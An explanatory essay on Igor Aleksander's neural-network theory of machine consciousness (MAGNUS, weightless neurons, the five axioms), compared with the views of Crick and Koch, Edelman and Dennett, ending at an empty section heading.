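# Igor Aleksander and the theories of consciousness of Crick and Koch, Edelman and Dennett

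## What was Aleksander's own account of consciousness?

Igor Aleksander is a neural engineer, now an emeritus professor at Imperial College London, who argued from the early 1990s that building artificial neural systems can help explain what it is to be conscious. At the time, Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch were looking for the brain activity that goes with particular conscious experiences. Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, held that experience selects among groups of neurons much as natural selection acts on organisms, and his group built robots to test the idea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that once science has explained the brain's functions, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Aleksander started from machines, and wrote in *The ghost in the machine* (1994),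 an article for Times Higher Education, that living brains are too complicated a place to begin.

Aleksander came to the subject reluctantly. He had worked on artificial neurons since the mid-1960s and had built a neural pattern recogniser by 1981. When an interviewer first suggested that one of his systems might count as conscious because it created internal representations of an outside world, he answered that this was "absolute rubbish", as he later told Julian Moore in the interview *Igor Aleksander*. He changed his mind, and wrote two books for general readers about why. *Impossible Minds* (1996) takes neurons to be the source of consciousness and tries to explain how, with some storytelling. *Maps of the Mind: How to Build a Mind* (2000) mixes his own career with a history of ideas about the mind. Both books discuss MAGNUS, the neural network system on which his group tested its ideas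 in the 1990s.

### The question he started from

Aleksander's essay "Can machines ever be conscious?" appeared in *Consciousness*, a special issue of the Times Higher Education Supplement published in April 1996 and introduced by Andrew Robinson. Aleksander began the essay by accepting that nobody can inspect another creature's consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that a complete account of a bat's brain would still not tell us what it is like to be the bat, and the same doubt applies to any machine. Aleksander wrote that whether an artefact counts as conscious "is in the gift of the beholder".

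So Aleksander asked instead what properties an organism, living or artificial, must have to decide that it is itself conscious. He argued that if an object lacks the machinery to make that decision, there is no principled basis for calling it conscious.

Aleksander pointed out that any machine could pass this test easily if it were fitted with a voice synthesiser that announces "I think, therefore I am". He dismissed such a device as a puppet, because a programmer has put the words into it. In his project the network had to reach its internal states by learning. The engineering problems were therefore how a network could store a vivid impression of sights and smells and recall it later, how it could come to represent what it can change in the world around it, and how it could acquire language for its own internal activity.

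One weakness of the question is that a system might have everything it needs to conclude that it is conscious and still be wrong. Aleksander addressed a similar objection. Some thinkers granted that his mechanisms might be necessary for consciousness but said they could never be sufficient, since something beyond the reach of science would always be missing. He compared this missing element to phlogiston, the substance chemists once invoked to explain burning, and said his critics had to show that neural mechanisms fall short. This shifts the burden of proof, but it will do little to persuade readers who find it obvious that a mechanism could run without any experience.

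Aleksander did not start from a definition of consciousness. In a shorter statement for the same supplement, *Hume's internal bundle grows a few extra knots* (1996), he gave what he called a "folk" description of it as being awake enough to notice one's surroundings and, with eyes closed in a quiet room, still having inner sensations a bit like those one has with eyes open. A machine fit for his purpose would therefore need inner states that resemble perceptions and can occur without them.

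### How the machine works

Most artificial neurons learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of their connections. Aleksander used a weightless neuron, which stores its responses in a lookup table. In *Designing Conscious Systems* (2009) he defined it as a device that receives a row of binary digits and outputs 0, 1 or *u*, where *u* means a random choice between 0 and 1. Every entry in the table starts as *u*. During training, an extra line supplies the desired output for the current input, and the neuron stores it as the response to that input. If later training contradicts a stored response, the entry returns to *u*.

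The neuron also generalises. When it receives an input it was not trained on, it gives the output of the nearest trained input. The distance between two inputs is the number of places in which their digits differ (the Hamming distance). Suppose a neuron with three inputs is trained to output 1 for 111 and 0 for 000. The pattern 110 differs from 111 in one place and from 000 in two, so the neuron outputs 1. The same rule determines the output for the other five untrained patterns, so two training examples fix all eight entries. If two trained patterns with opposite outputs are equally near, the output is random.

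Many such neurons are connected to a picture made of binary points, and each neuron samples some of the points at random. During training, each neuron needs a target output. Aleksander's idea was to take the targets from the picture itself, by wiring it to the neurons' teaching lines as well. In this process, called iconic learning, the network learns to reproduce the picture in its outputs.

The next step is to add feedback, so that each neuron samples the network's own outputs as well as the picture. This makes the network a state machine, whose next state is a function *f*(*s*, *i*) of its present state *s* and its input *i*. Training builds up the function *f*.

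Feedback allows a learned pattern to outlast its cause, as an extension of the three-digit example shows. Suppose there are three neurons, each receiving all three digits of both the input and the state. They learn to output 1 when input and state are both 111, and 0 when both are 000. If the network is in state 111 and the input changes to 100, which was not used in training, each neuron receives 100111. This differs from 111111 in two places and from 000000 in four, so every neuron outputs 1 and the state stays at 111. If the input changed instead to 000, which was used in training, each neuron would receive 000111. This differs from both trained patterns in three places, so the state would break up at random. The state therefore persists only if the new input is neutral. Aleksander and Morton (2019), in *Systems with 'subjective feelings'*, build this into the theory with a special input,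 φ, which represents a "perceptually unattended" situation and by definition creates no state of its own.

Aleksander and Morton then extend the account from single patterns to experience over time. A machine that learns one scene and then another also learns the transition between the two states. If a state has led to different successors on different occasions, the machine under φ can move to any of them, with probabilities that depend on its training and technology. The machine builds up a web of states about past experience, linked by possible transitions, and can wander through it when outside input is not driving it. They write that in living things this is called thought.

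The whole web of states is the state structure, which Aleksander identified with the organism's mind. He held this view for decades. In the short 1996 statement, he located the mechanism for consciousness in a "rich structure of such states". Gamez (2014), summarising a later book by Aleksander and Morton, reports the hypothesis that a mind is the state structure of specialised parts of a neural brain, living or artificial, created through iconic learning. The claim concerns the organisation of the states, which resemble their subjects as photographs do but also lead on to one another and guide action.

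A 2009 simulation of Betty, a tool-making crow at Oxford, gives an idea of the scale and limits of Aleksander's models. He trained a network on a sequence of pictures in which a bendable rod is made into a tool and used to get a food canister out of a jar. When shown the jar, canister and rod, the network ran through the remaining steps internally, and when shown an empty jar, it went to a state for taking no action. The caption gives the number of neurons as 2,076, but a grid of 144 by 144 has 20,736. The text also has each neuron sampling 144 points of the input and 144 of the state, while the caption has 72 of each. The network recalled the solution rather than inventing it, since the training sequence included a successful trial. Aleksander called the result only "quasi-phenomenal" because it represents the scene as an onlooker would see it, not as the crow would.

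### The blue banana

The title of the American edition of the second book refers to machines with imagination, which goes beyond recall. The usual example is a blue banana with red spots, a fruit that nobody has seen. According to the publisher's description of Aleksander's *How to Build a Mind* (2003 paperback), when he asked MAGNUS in words for such a banana, the image appeared on its screen in seconds.

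In *Designing Conscious Systems* Aleksander described fictional imagination as a by-product of language. A person who has never seen an igloo can picture one on hearing that it is made of ice bricks. A network trained to copy its input can also produce something it has never met if words are part of that input during iconic learning. The words can later call up the states that went with them, and a new combination of words can call up a new combination of parts.

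The rule for weightless neurons suggests that this requires a suitable network layout. For example, a neuron meant to signal "blue here" might have four inputs, which register the words "banana", "ball", "yellow" and "blue". Suppose it has been trained to output 0 for a yellow banana (1010) and 1 for a blue ball (0101). The phrase "blue banana" (1001) differs from each in two places, so the output is random. A neuron that receives only the two colour words would output 1, because "blue" matches its training exactly. Colours and shapes therefore recombine cleanly if partly separate groups of neurons handle them, and the spots would also need some separation. This explanation of the banana is reconstructed from the published rule and is not Aleksander's own, but it suggests that the imagining depends partly on how the designer lays out the network, as well as on what the network learns.

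The screen also mattered to Aleksander because the states of MAGNUS (Multiple Automata of General Neural Units) are pictures, so an observer can look at them. In the 1994 article he wrote that he could "get into Magnus's cocoon" and know directly what it is like to be Magnus. This claims too much, because the display shows the content of a state, while Nagel's bat example puts in doubt whether it is like anything to be in that state. Elsewhere in the article Aleksander was more careful, calling artificial consciousness a "usable, explanatory metaphor" and leaving the final judgement to his readers.

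### From one postulate to five axioms

Aleksander kept the machinery but changed how he presented the theory. In the mid-1990s he set it out as a postulate with corollaries. The postulate, which he took from Crick and extended to artificial systems, is that the firing of some neurons is responsible for conscious states, whether in a brain or a manufactured object. The corollaries cover particular properties, including selfhood, will, emotion and qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). He counted twelve corollaries in 1994 and twelve in a journal paper, *Neuroconsciousness* (1996), but in his tutorial slides *Models Consciousness* (2004) he counted eleven in *Impossible Minds*. The exact number matters little, since *Neuroconsciousness* treats the definition of consciousness as an open-ended series of properties.

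By 2000 Aleksander's emphasis had moved to point of view. Curtis Karnow, who reviewed *How to Build a Mind* for Leonardo Digital Reviews in 2001, reports that it argues consciousness is nothing more than "ego-centered world representation". On this view, to be conscious of a cup is to represent where it stands in relation to one's body and what one might do with it, such as drink from it. In the same year Aleksander and his colleague Barry Dunmall published the theory of depiction, which supplies a mechanism for something very similar.

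Aleksander used the idea of depiction to explain why the world seems wide and still, even though only the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, sees sharply, and it is always moving. He proposed that signals from the muscles select which neurons copy which part of the scene. In his 2009 example, the eye first rests on the nose of a face, and the neurons at position (0, 0) learn to copy the nose. The gaze then shifts slightly to an ear, and the muscle signals select the neurons at position (1, 0), which learn to copy the ear. This builds up an inner picture that is larger than the fovea's view and stays still while the eye moves. He called this tying of "what" signals to "where" signals "locking", and cited recordings from animal brains as evidence that it occurs there too.

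He introduced the axioms at a meeting in Skövde, Sweden, in 2001 and published them with Dunmall in 2003. They are five statements about what being conscious feels like, and he paired each with a mechanism that could support it. He knew that psychologists distrust introspection but thought it an acceptable source of designs. The 2004 slides list the pairs as follows.

| Axiom | Mechanism |
| --- | --- |
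| Perception: I am in the middle of a world "out there" | Muscle signals lock each sensory signal to a place, which gives depiction |
| Imagination: I can recall such worlds and imagine others | Feedback loops keep depictive firing going |
| Attention: I am conscious only of what I attend to | Signals that locate important events steer the senses; internally generated motor signals can do the same for imagined scenes |
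| Planning: I imagine future events and act to get what I want | Learned depictive states form chains, which feedback replays in imagination |
| Emotion: my emotions affect my decisions and my decisions affect them | Other structures continually evaluate perceived and imagined events before action, with a global effect on depiction |

Aleksander treated the self as a corollary rather than an item on the list. In his view, an organism that combines these kinds of depiction will arrive at descriptions beginning with the word "I". He also reworded Nagel's question to ask what the bat's brain must do so that the bat can know what it is like to be a bat. Both ideas lead back to the question of 1996.

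Aleksander wrote that the five axioms seem to be a necessary set, but that a sufficient set "may be very large and investigator dependent". He was conceding only that his list might be too short, whereas his 1996 critics thought that no list of mechanisms could ever be enough. Still, by his own account, a machine that satisfied all five axioms would not necessarily be conscious, so they are more useful for ruling out candidates than for confirming that a machine is conscious.

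No machine in his 2004 list of past work satisfied all five axioms. The list covers imagined colours and shapes (1998), face recognition with eye movements (1999), planning (2001) and a mobile robot (2002). It tags each project with the axioms it addressed, and none has the tag for emotion. He noted that the robot, which picked out a colour of interest and went to get it, managed half of the planning axiom.

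### Rivals in invented conversations

According to its publisher, Aleksander's *How to Build a Mind* contains imagined dialogues whose speakers include Descartes, Locke, Hume, Kant, Wittgenstein, Francis Crick and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Karnow also mentions a made-up radio interview with contemporary experts, including Dennett and the mathematician Roger Penrose, who believes that no computer could be conscious. The interview is probably in the tenth chapter, "Starting the Week with Consciousness", whose title plays on the BBC radio discussion programme *Start the Week*.

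Aleksander wrote every line that "Crick" and "Dennett" speak in these scenes. The lines are evidence of how he understood his rivals, or of how he wanted a general reader to understand them, and quoting them as the two men's own views would be a mistake. Robinson's supplement has better sources for those views within a page or two of Aleksander's essay: statements by Dennett and Koch under their own names, and remarks Crick made to a journalist.

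### Karnow's objections

Karnow disliked the conversations and most of the rest of the book. He wrote that the conversations were too sketchy to be useful and that the treatment of past and present thinkers was "thin gruel". It covered some two thousand years of philosophy in just under ninety pages, which he thought was not enough for readers who knew the thinkers and irritating to those with some background. He also found less than he had hoped about the engineering, which Aleksander was well placed to describe. Some of this is a matter of taste in a book for the general public, and other reviewers enjoyed it. The sketchiness matters more to anyone comparing theories, because someone who read only this book would know the rival views only in outline.

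Karnow's other complaint is about the theory itself. Aleksander's examples are visual ones, in which the machine is here and other things are over there. Karnow accepted that a network can represent such relations. But people also have relations to what they want, fear, remember and make up, and Karnow wrote that Aleksander simply assumed those relations work like the visual ones. He allowed that Aleksander might be right, "but we don't know that yet".

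Aleksander had the most to say in reply about memory. A state that persists without input is already a kind of memory, though nothing in the pattern marks it as past rather than present. A later system, VisAw, at least separates seeing from imagining. According to his Robohub article *Machine consciousness* (2014), VisAw uses over 20,000 simulated neurons and looks around pictures of faces with an artificial fovea. It detects whether the outside world or its own internal activity is mainly driving its state, and labels the display accordingly.

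Aleksander addressed desire later, proposing in 2009 that a need such as hunger determines which paths an organism follows through its state structure, so that a hungry organism runs through sequences that end in food. Aleksander and Morton add that in some networks the states grow more and more like one particular state, called an attractor, until the network settles there. If an input or an internal state represents something wanted, the path to the attractor represents the steps towards getting it. In their example, a machine that can move in four directions learns which move goes with which state, so that a path through its states is also a route through its world. This extends the visual account to wanting, since the object of desire is a place in the state structure and need not be in view.

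Aleksander's account deals less well with fear. Under the emotion axiom, one part of the machine evaluates states by the rewards or discouragements that followed them before. That might explain why an animal avoids something, but it leaves open how being afraid differs from merely scoring an option low, and Karnow could fairly say that his point stands. Aleksander kept returning to the subject. He, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee gave a paper called "Will and Emotions: A Machine Model that Shuns Illusions" at the AISB convention (2005), and the revised edition of *Impossible Minds* has a section on "Emotion in Deciding Things". But in 2009 he still listed both volition and emotion as matters for current research, and in the 2014 article he acknowledged that VisAw did not address the fourth and fifth axioms. By then he had also reworded the fifth as the capacity to decide what actions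 to take, and the word "emotion" no longer appeared in the list.

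## How did his approach differ from Crick and Koch's search for neural correlates?

Crick and Koch used the term "neural correlate of consciousness" for the brain activity they were looking for. They announced the search in a 1990 paper, "Toward a Neurobiological Theory of Consciousness", and proposed a first candidate, 40-hertz oscillations in neural activity, which they thought could play a key role in consciousness. As the science journalist John Horgan recounts in *The Neuroscientist*, experiments on cats and other animals had suggested that when the brain focuses on an object such as a red ball, the neurons that respond to it fire in step, about 40 times a second. Different neurons respond to the ball's colour and its shape, and firing in step might mark the colour and shape as belonging to one object.

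Crick and Koch chose vision as their test case because, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in its account of Crick, scientists already knew a great deal about the visual parts of the brain. Vision also allows experiments in which the viewer's experience changes while the picture stays the same. At a conference in Tucson in 1994, Koch showed an image that can be seen as either a vase or two faces in profile. Neurons whose activity changes when the viewer switches between the two are better candidates for neural correlates of consciousness than neurons that respond only to the picture.

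The philosopher John Searle thought vision was a good choice, but in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) pointed out that recognising a friend's face in a crowd takes more processing than anyone understands, and guessed that the breakthrough would come from a simpler system. Aleksander had given a similar reason for starting with machines. But Searle held that a simulated mental state is no more a mental state than a simulated explosion is an explosion, so he would not have accepted Aleksander's machines.

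By 1996 Koch had a "tentative hypothesis" that specific neurons mediate awareness, which he set out in a statement for the newspaper supplement that Robinson introduced in *Science's inner frontier*. He thought it likely that these neurons lie in a particular layer across parts of the cortex, have a particular shape and connect to the planning areas in the frontal lobes. Experiments then under way suggested that the earliest part of the visual cortex contains no such neurons. Koch also described a test that would go beyond correlation, in which directly stimulating the right set of these neurons in an awake person should produce the matching experience. The technique did not exist, and Koch called finding the neurons "just another step".

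### Crick on why experience is private

In the same supplement, Crick explained why nobody can fully convey an experience to anyone else. He described the brain as a rough hierarchy in which one level might code for movement and another for colour. Each level recodes the information it receives, so neurons at different levels respond to very different things. To produce speech, the brain must recode the information again. A listener therefore gets only the last version and cannot work back from it to the activity in the speaker's brain.

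This explains well why descriptions are so limited, but it explains less of the puzzle that worried Nagel. Someone who sees only the output of any device with several stages of processing can't observe the early stages. A digital camera is such a device, and few people would say it has private experiences.

Crick's explanation also bears on MAGNUS, although Aleksander is not known to have made this comparison. The states of MAGNUS are pictures on a screen, so an observer reads them before any recoding into words. If privacy were only a matter of recoding, Aleksander would have been right to think he could know directly what it is like to be Magnus, so anyone who doubts that he could must think privacy involves something more.

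Crick and Aleksander also treated introspection differently. Crick warned that people are often wrong about what goes on in their brains. For instance, they think they see clearly in all directions, when only the centre of their gaze is sharp. Aleksander treated the same illusion as a specification for a mechanism. These views are compatible, because Crick allowed that subjective experience is in a sense real and objected only to treating it as a true account of the brain. Aleksander's axioms describe how things seem, and he looked for the account of the mechanism elsewhere.

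### What Aleksander took from them

Aleksander drew most clearly on Crick for the postulate about neural firing, which he extended from brains to manufactured objects. *How to Build a Mind* has a chapter called "MAGNUS in South Kensington and Pasadena", according to the bookseller Akademika's contents list. Imperial College is in South Kensington, and the California Institute of Technology, where Koch then worked, is in Pasadena. The chapter title doesn't show whether Aleksander agreed with Koch.

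The extension to manufactured objects changes which facts about neurons are important. Koch expected the cells' shape, layer and connections to matter, and an extract from his 2004 book, published by Caltech, still lists whether special cell types underlie the neural correlate as an open question. Crick, in a passage quoted on The Information Philosopher's *Francis Crick* page, similarly called it premature to describe the brain as a black box, especially in the language of programmable computers, because the brain's own language "is based on neurons".

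Aleksander's reason for using neurons differed from Crick and Koch's. In his 1996 essay, he wrote that he chose neural networks because they can learn and generalise, not because they mimic the brain. In *Designing Conscious Systems*, he argued that the environment largely determines mental states, and that the same structure of states can arise even when the physical wiring differs considerably. If so, Koch's awareness neurons might be one of many ways to produce awareness. But if particular cells matter, as Koch thought, a network of lookup tables could copy the pattern of states and still lack whatever produces awareness.

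An experiment could in principle favour one side. Suppose two types of cell carried the same visual information and took part in the same loops, but only one type produced an experience when stimulated. That would count against the idea that the structure of states is enough for experience, unless the other type affected later states differently.

### Does a design explain more than a correlation?

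At the same 1994 conference, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that work like Crick and Koch's could not explain why experience accompanies brain functions at all, a question he called the hard problem. Koch was unimpressed by Chalmers's alternative, that information itself has an experiential side. According to Horgan, Koch asked Chalmers at a reception why he didn't just say that the Holy Ghost comes down and makes the brain conscious. This was a good retort to an untestable theory, but it didn't answer his objection. Even a successful stimulation experiment would show that certain neurons produce an experience, but not why. Crick openly admitted that he had said almost nothing about qualia "except to brush it to one side and hope for the best".

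A design specification seems to explain more than a correlation does. Someone who builds a network that keeps a picture after its source has gone knows why it does so, because the feedback and the training rule explain it. Aleksander thought this gave him a way to approach the hard problem. In 2009 he summarised the problem as the claim that science can study the body but find only correlations with the mind. He proposed to address it through automata theory, which relates a machine's physical structure to its state structure.

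For example, three neurons that each output 0 or 1 have eight possible states. Which state follows which depends on training as well as wiring, so the same three neurons trained on different pictures will move through the states differently. But anyone who knows the wiring, the stored responses and the input can work out each next state, or the probabilities where the next state is random. The state structure can therefore be derived from the physical machine without relying on correlations.

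The objection returns at the step from state structure to experience. Someone could know every transition among the eight states without knowing whether the machine feels anything, and the same is true of a machine with billions of neurons. Aleksander acknowledged in 2009 that researchers still had to show how the inner states of a state machine "can become subjective". He had identified the mind with the state structure. If a critic accepted that, there would be little left to explain, but the critic's objection is that the identification itself needs an argument.

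Crick and Koch had one practical advantage. A person looking at the vase and faces can report which of them they see, and an experimenter can compare the reports with the activity of neurons. A machine's report that it is conscious can't serve as a check in this way, because its truth is in dispute. Aleksander's method is better at explaining what a mechanism does, but theirs is better at testing whether the mechanism has anything to do with awareness. He partly recognised this, since he also looked for his mechanisms in real brains.

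### Cells that follow the gaze

Aleksander and Dunmall's paper on depiction appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in January 2000. The theory needs the muscle signals because an object's image moves across the retina when the eyes turn, even if the object stays still. Suppose a lamp is 10 degrees to the right of a person's nose. When the eyes look straight ahead, its image falls 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. When they turn 10 degrees towards the lamp, the image moves to the centre. A neuron that registers only the position on the retina would respond differently in the two cases, but a system that adds the eye's angle to that position gets 10 degrees both times and so represents the lamp as stationary.

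Recordings from animals suggest that the brain has what it needs to compute this sum. In his 2004 slides, Aleksander listed thirteen studies, published between 1989 and 2001, as evidence of "locking" between sensory and muscular signals. They include reports of gaze-dependent cells in the visual area V3, cells tied to head position in the parietal cortex, and cells in a nearby area that respond to arm movements. In 2009 he wrote that such indexing is "highly present in the brain".

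The studies support the claim that brains could build a depiction. They give much weaker support to the claim that depiction makes a state conscious, because an animal needs to locate things to reach for them, whether or not it is aware of them. These cells are also found in so many areas that their presence is a poor guide to which activity is conscious.

Two kinds of finding would count against the theory. The first is locked firing without awareness. Blindsight comes close to this, because people with certain brain injuries say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can respond nonverbally to things there. If some of them use gaze-locked neurons to locate those things, then locking is not enough for awareness. The second is a patient who lost the gaze signals but still experienced a stable world "out there", which would suggest that locking is not necessary.

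Aleksander's position may also conflict with Koch's. Koch thought there were no awareness neurons in V1 (the striate cortex), the earliest part of the visual cortex. Aleksander's list includes a study that he summarised as finding gaze effects "all over striate cortex", and another on the coding of viewing distance in V1. If all locked firing belongs to the conscious depiction, V1 takes part in awareness and Koch was wrong. Aleksander could avoid this by saying that V1 only supplies signals to the depiction, but he would then need something besides locking to identify the conscious cells. This contrast comes from comparing their published positions, and neither man is known to have raised it with the other.

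### One network, two verdicts

David Gamez, then a doctoral student at the University of Essex, found a way to compare theories of consciousness on the same machine. *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (Gamez, 2008) describes a network that controls the eye movements of SIMNOS, a simulated robot with a humanlike skeleton and muscles. The network's neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, as real ones do. It learns which sensory input follows which eye movement, then uses this knowledge to "imagine" the results of possible movements and avoid looking at things that have a bad effect on its "emotions". Gamez ran the network on his own simulator, which can handle up to 100,000 neurons.

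He then used several theories to predict what, if anything, the network experienced from moment to moment. These included Aleksander's axioms and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's information integration theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole that carries more information than they do separately. To calculate phi, Tononi's measure of this, for a group of neurons, one finds the weakest place to cut the group in two and measures how much information the halves exchange across the cut.

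The full calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of neurons grows. A group of 10 neurons can be cut in two in 511 ways, and a group of 100 in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Choosing which groups to test adds further work, so Gamez had to use shortcuts and approximations. Applying the axioms does not involve this calculation, but someone must judge whether a given pattern of firing counts as depiction or imagination.

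The two theories can disagree because Tononi's favours neurons with high phi and Aleksander's favours neurons that depict something. A tightly connected group of neurons that only suppresses eye movements could have high phi but depict nothing. A visual layer whose firing is locked to eye position could depict the scene well but have low phi because its neurons hardly interact.

Gamez's method makes such disagreements precise, which is an improvement on general argument, but it cannot settle them because there is no independent evidence of what the network experiences. Aleksander knew the work well because he examined the thesis. In a separate review, *Progress in machine consciousness*, Gamez (2008) argued that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold, and that a machine with an architecture linked to human consciousness might likewise not be conscious.

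### Koch and the conscious machine

In 2001 the Swartz Foundation, which funds brain research, brought philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists together to discuss whether a machine could be conscious. Koch, one of the organisers, wrote that the participants agreed they knew of no law or principle that "forbids the existence of subjective feelings in artefacts designed or evolved by humans".

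Aleksander quoted this near the start of his 2009 paper. He found both optimism and a challenge in it, and said it had led to several projects to build machines with subjective states. It is a fair enough reason to try, but very weak evidence that any particular machine could succeed, since the absence of a known prohibition doesn't supply a method. The word "artefacts" is also broader than "computers", which became important when Koch's views changed.

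In 1994 Koch dismissed talk of conscious computers as fit for "late-night conversations over beer". By 2009 he was defending Tononi's theory, including its implication that even a single proton has a tiny amount of consciousness. His 2019 book is titled *The Feeling of Life Itself: Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*. According to a review by the neuroscientist Steven Rose (2019), Koch argues in it that a computer might pass for human in conversation but would always be a zombie, with no experience. Koch compares this to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make the inside of the computer wet.

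This brought Koch closer to Aleksander in one respect. On his website, Koch describes the theory in *The Feeling of Life Itself* as one that "starts with experience", as Aleksander's axioms do. But they disagree about the mechanism. Koch requires the physical machine itself to have the right causes and effects among its parts, whereas Aleksander allows the right states to belong to a virtual machine, which exists as a pattern of operation on another machine. MAGNUS ran as a simulation on a computer, so by Koch's 2019 standard it could not have been conscious, however many axioms it satisfied. Koch's position is still compatible with his 2001 statement, because an artefact with a different physical design might meet his standard.

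In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers that scientists would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in June 2023, as The Information Philosopher's *Neural Correlates of Consciousness* page records. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests on 256 people of predictions from Tononi's theory and from global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The collaboration did not test Aleksander's theory. Some predictions of both tested theories held up, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that Tononi's theory predicted, or the general burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

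## Where did he agree and disagree with Edelman?

Edelman built machines to test his theory, so he was closer to Aleksander in method than Crick and Koch were. Edelman had published *Neural Darwinism* (1987), *The Remembered Present* (1989) and *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992) before Aleksander's *Impossible Minds* appeared. His book with Tononi, *Consciousness: How Matter Becomes Imagination*, came out in 2000, the same year as Aleksander's *How to Build a Mind*.

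Little is known about what Aleksander thought of this work. His 2004 slides survey others' research on machine consciousness without mentioning Edelman. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray reviewed the two books of 2000 together in *Tales of mystery and imagination* (Times Higher Education, 2000) and reported no comment by either side on the other. The agreements and disagreements described here therefore come from comparing Aleksander's published positions with Edelman's, and Aleksander is not known to have argued them himself.

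### How neural Darwinism works

Edelman's theory starts with how brains grow. Genes do not fix the wiring in detail. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, explains that cells in the embryo move about and compete for connections, and that in some regions up to 70 percent of the neurons die before development is complete. Even identical twins end up with differently wired brains. The surviving neurons form groups that are more densely connected internally than to other neurons. Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)*, a programmer's guide to Edelman's books, says the smallest groups have between 50 and 10,000 neurons. Groups with different wiring can do the same job, which Edelman called degeneracy.

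Experience then selects among the groups by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Suppose a young animal has a hundred groups that each move its arm slightly differently when a light comes on. The groups receive no instructions, but a few happen to move the arm towards the light. If the animal has an inborn preference for light, its value system (the neurons that signal when something good or bad has happened) strengthens the connections that were just active. This makes the arm more likely to move the same way next time. The analogy with Darwin is loose, because successful groups grow stronger but do not reproduce. Crick saw no worthwhile comparison with natural selection and called the theory "neural Edelmanism".

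The last part of the theory is reentry, in which maps in the cortex signal back and forth along many parallel pathways. A map is a sheet of neurons whose layout matches that of a sense organ such as the retina, and the human visual cortex alone has more than thirty. One map may respond to an object's edges and another to its movement, and reentry lets each use what the others have detected. As John Searle put it in a 1995 review of Edelman's books in The New York Review of Books, this lets the brain sort an unlabelled world into categories with no program and no little man inside to guide it.

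None of this machinery is conscious yet. To explain primary consciousness, his term for simple sensations and perceptions, Edelman added a memory that links past categories to their value for the animal, a way of ordering events in time, and a distinction between the animal and everything else. Reentrant connections join this memory to current perception. A dog that once burned its nose on a stove would see the glow, feel the warmth and sense the danger as one scene. Edelman called this "the remembered present", because the past shapes the scene even though the dog cannot think about the past as such. He thought chimpanzees have primary consciousness, and that most mammals and birds probably do too.

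Higher-order consciousness needs a concept of the self, which Edelman thought could come only from social life. Language lets people relate that self to a past and a future, and so make plans that do not depend on what is in front of them.

Searle thought Edelman's theory the most profound biological theory of consciousness he had seen, but objected that a brain could have all the features it describes and still be unconscious. On the problem of qualia, Edelman wrote in 1989 that science cannot say why warmth feels warm, and argued in 1992 that each person's qualia are different and so fall outside general laws. Searle answered that everyone's fingerprints are different too, and there is still a science of skin. By 2004, in the interview *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman was identifying qualia with the fine discriminations that reentry makes possible. This proposes what qualia are, but doesn't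 answer Searle's question of why making a discrimination should feel like anything.

### What the robots did

By 1990, Edelman's group had described Darwin III, a simulated eye and touch-sensitive arm in a simulated world. It had 50 maps, about 50,000 cells and over 620,000 connections. The designers built in a few values, such as a preference for light over darkness, and the system developed its own categories of objects. A physical robot called NOMAD followed, and both existed before *Impossible Minds*. They made it more plausible that selection and reentry could produce categories, though Edelman did not claim that either machine was conscious.

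Darwin VIII came after both of Aleksander's books. It was a brain-based device, a mobile robot controlled by a simulated nervous system modelled on brain anatomy. The simulation had 28 neural areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. In *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues used it to study how a brain keeps track of which features belong together. If a red diamond and a green square are both in view, the units for red, green, diamond and square are all active, but the same four units would be active for a green diamond and a red square.

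The robot solved this problem using timing. Each unit had a firing rate and a phase, which stood for when it fired. When the robot approached a red diamond and a green diamond, the units responding to the red one shared one phase and those responding to the green one shared another. The robot explored by itself and learned to associate one target object with a sound it was built to treat as a reward. It then turned towards the target even as its movement changed the size and position of everything in view. When the researchers cut certain reentrant connections, it could no longer tell the objects apart reliably.

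So reentry contributed to this robot's performance. But the designers had given every unit a phase, and a machine built without phases might solve the problem another way, for instance by attending to one place at a time. The experiment also gives no evidence about whether the robot experienced the diamond.

### Does a mind have to develop by selection?

Edelman's main complaint about computers was that a programmer supplies the categories in advance. Aleksander's weightless neurons are trained with a desired output that comes from the picture itself, so nobody has to label what the picture shows. Supplying a desired output still looks like the kind of instruction Edelman wanted to avoid, but the two men were closer on the question of categories than their training methods suggest.

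Aleksander and Edelman disagree more about what a mind requires. If a selected network and a trained network had exactly the same states and the same transitions between them, Aleksander would say they had the same mind. Edelman could reply that the case is unrealistic, because selection leaves many varied groups of neurons that can respond to something new. That is a good reason to expect selected systems to be more adaptable, but a weaker reason to deny experience to a trained network that matched one in every respect.

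Edelman also attacked the comparison between brains and Turing machines, the idealised computers that read symbols from a tape. In a passage quoted by Conscious Entities (2014), he objected that for a brain the "table of states and state transitions is unknown", that the inputs have no fixed meanings and that the rules are not applied consistently. Aleksander's state machines avoid much of this criticism because they build their table from experience, their inputs do not need assigned meanings, and some of their transitions are random. A theory of this kind also does not depend on anyone having written out the table for a real brain.

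Darwin X, a later robot from Edelman's institute, gives some support to Aleksander's view that different wiring can produce the same states. It had simulated place cells, neurons that respond when the robot is in a particular spot. According to *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, very different patterns of activity led to the same place response on different trials, and the response stayed stable when the researchers disabled one or more senses. Edelman would have called this degeneracy. The result shows that some details of the wiring can vary, but not whether the overall anatomy can.

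Edelman did not insist on living cells, but he wrote in 1992 that "the close imitation of uniquely biological structures will be required". Clancey concluded that this made him as much a functionalist as Dennett, because Edelman required a particular organisation rather than a particular material. Aleksander moved some way towards Edelman's position, describing one of his own architectures in 2004 as "heavily influenced by how the brain is structured". However, this was a design choice that Aleksander's theory did not require.

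### Two uses of "re-entry"

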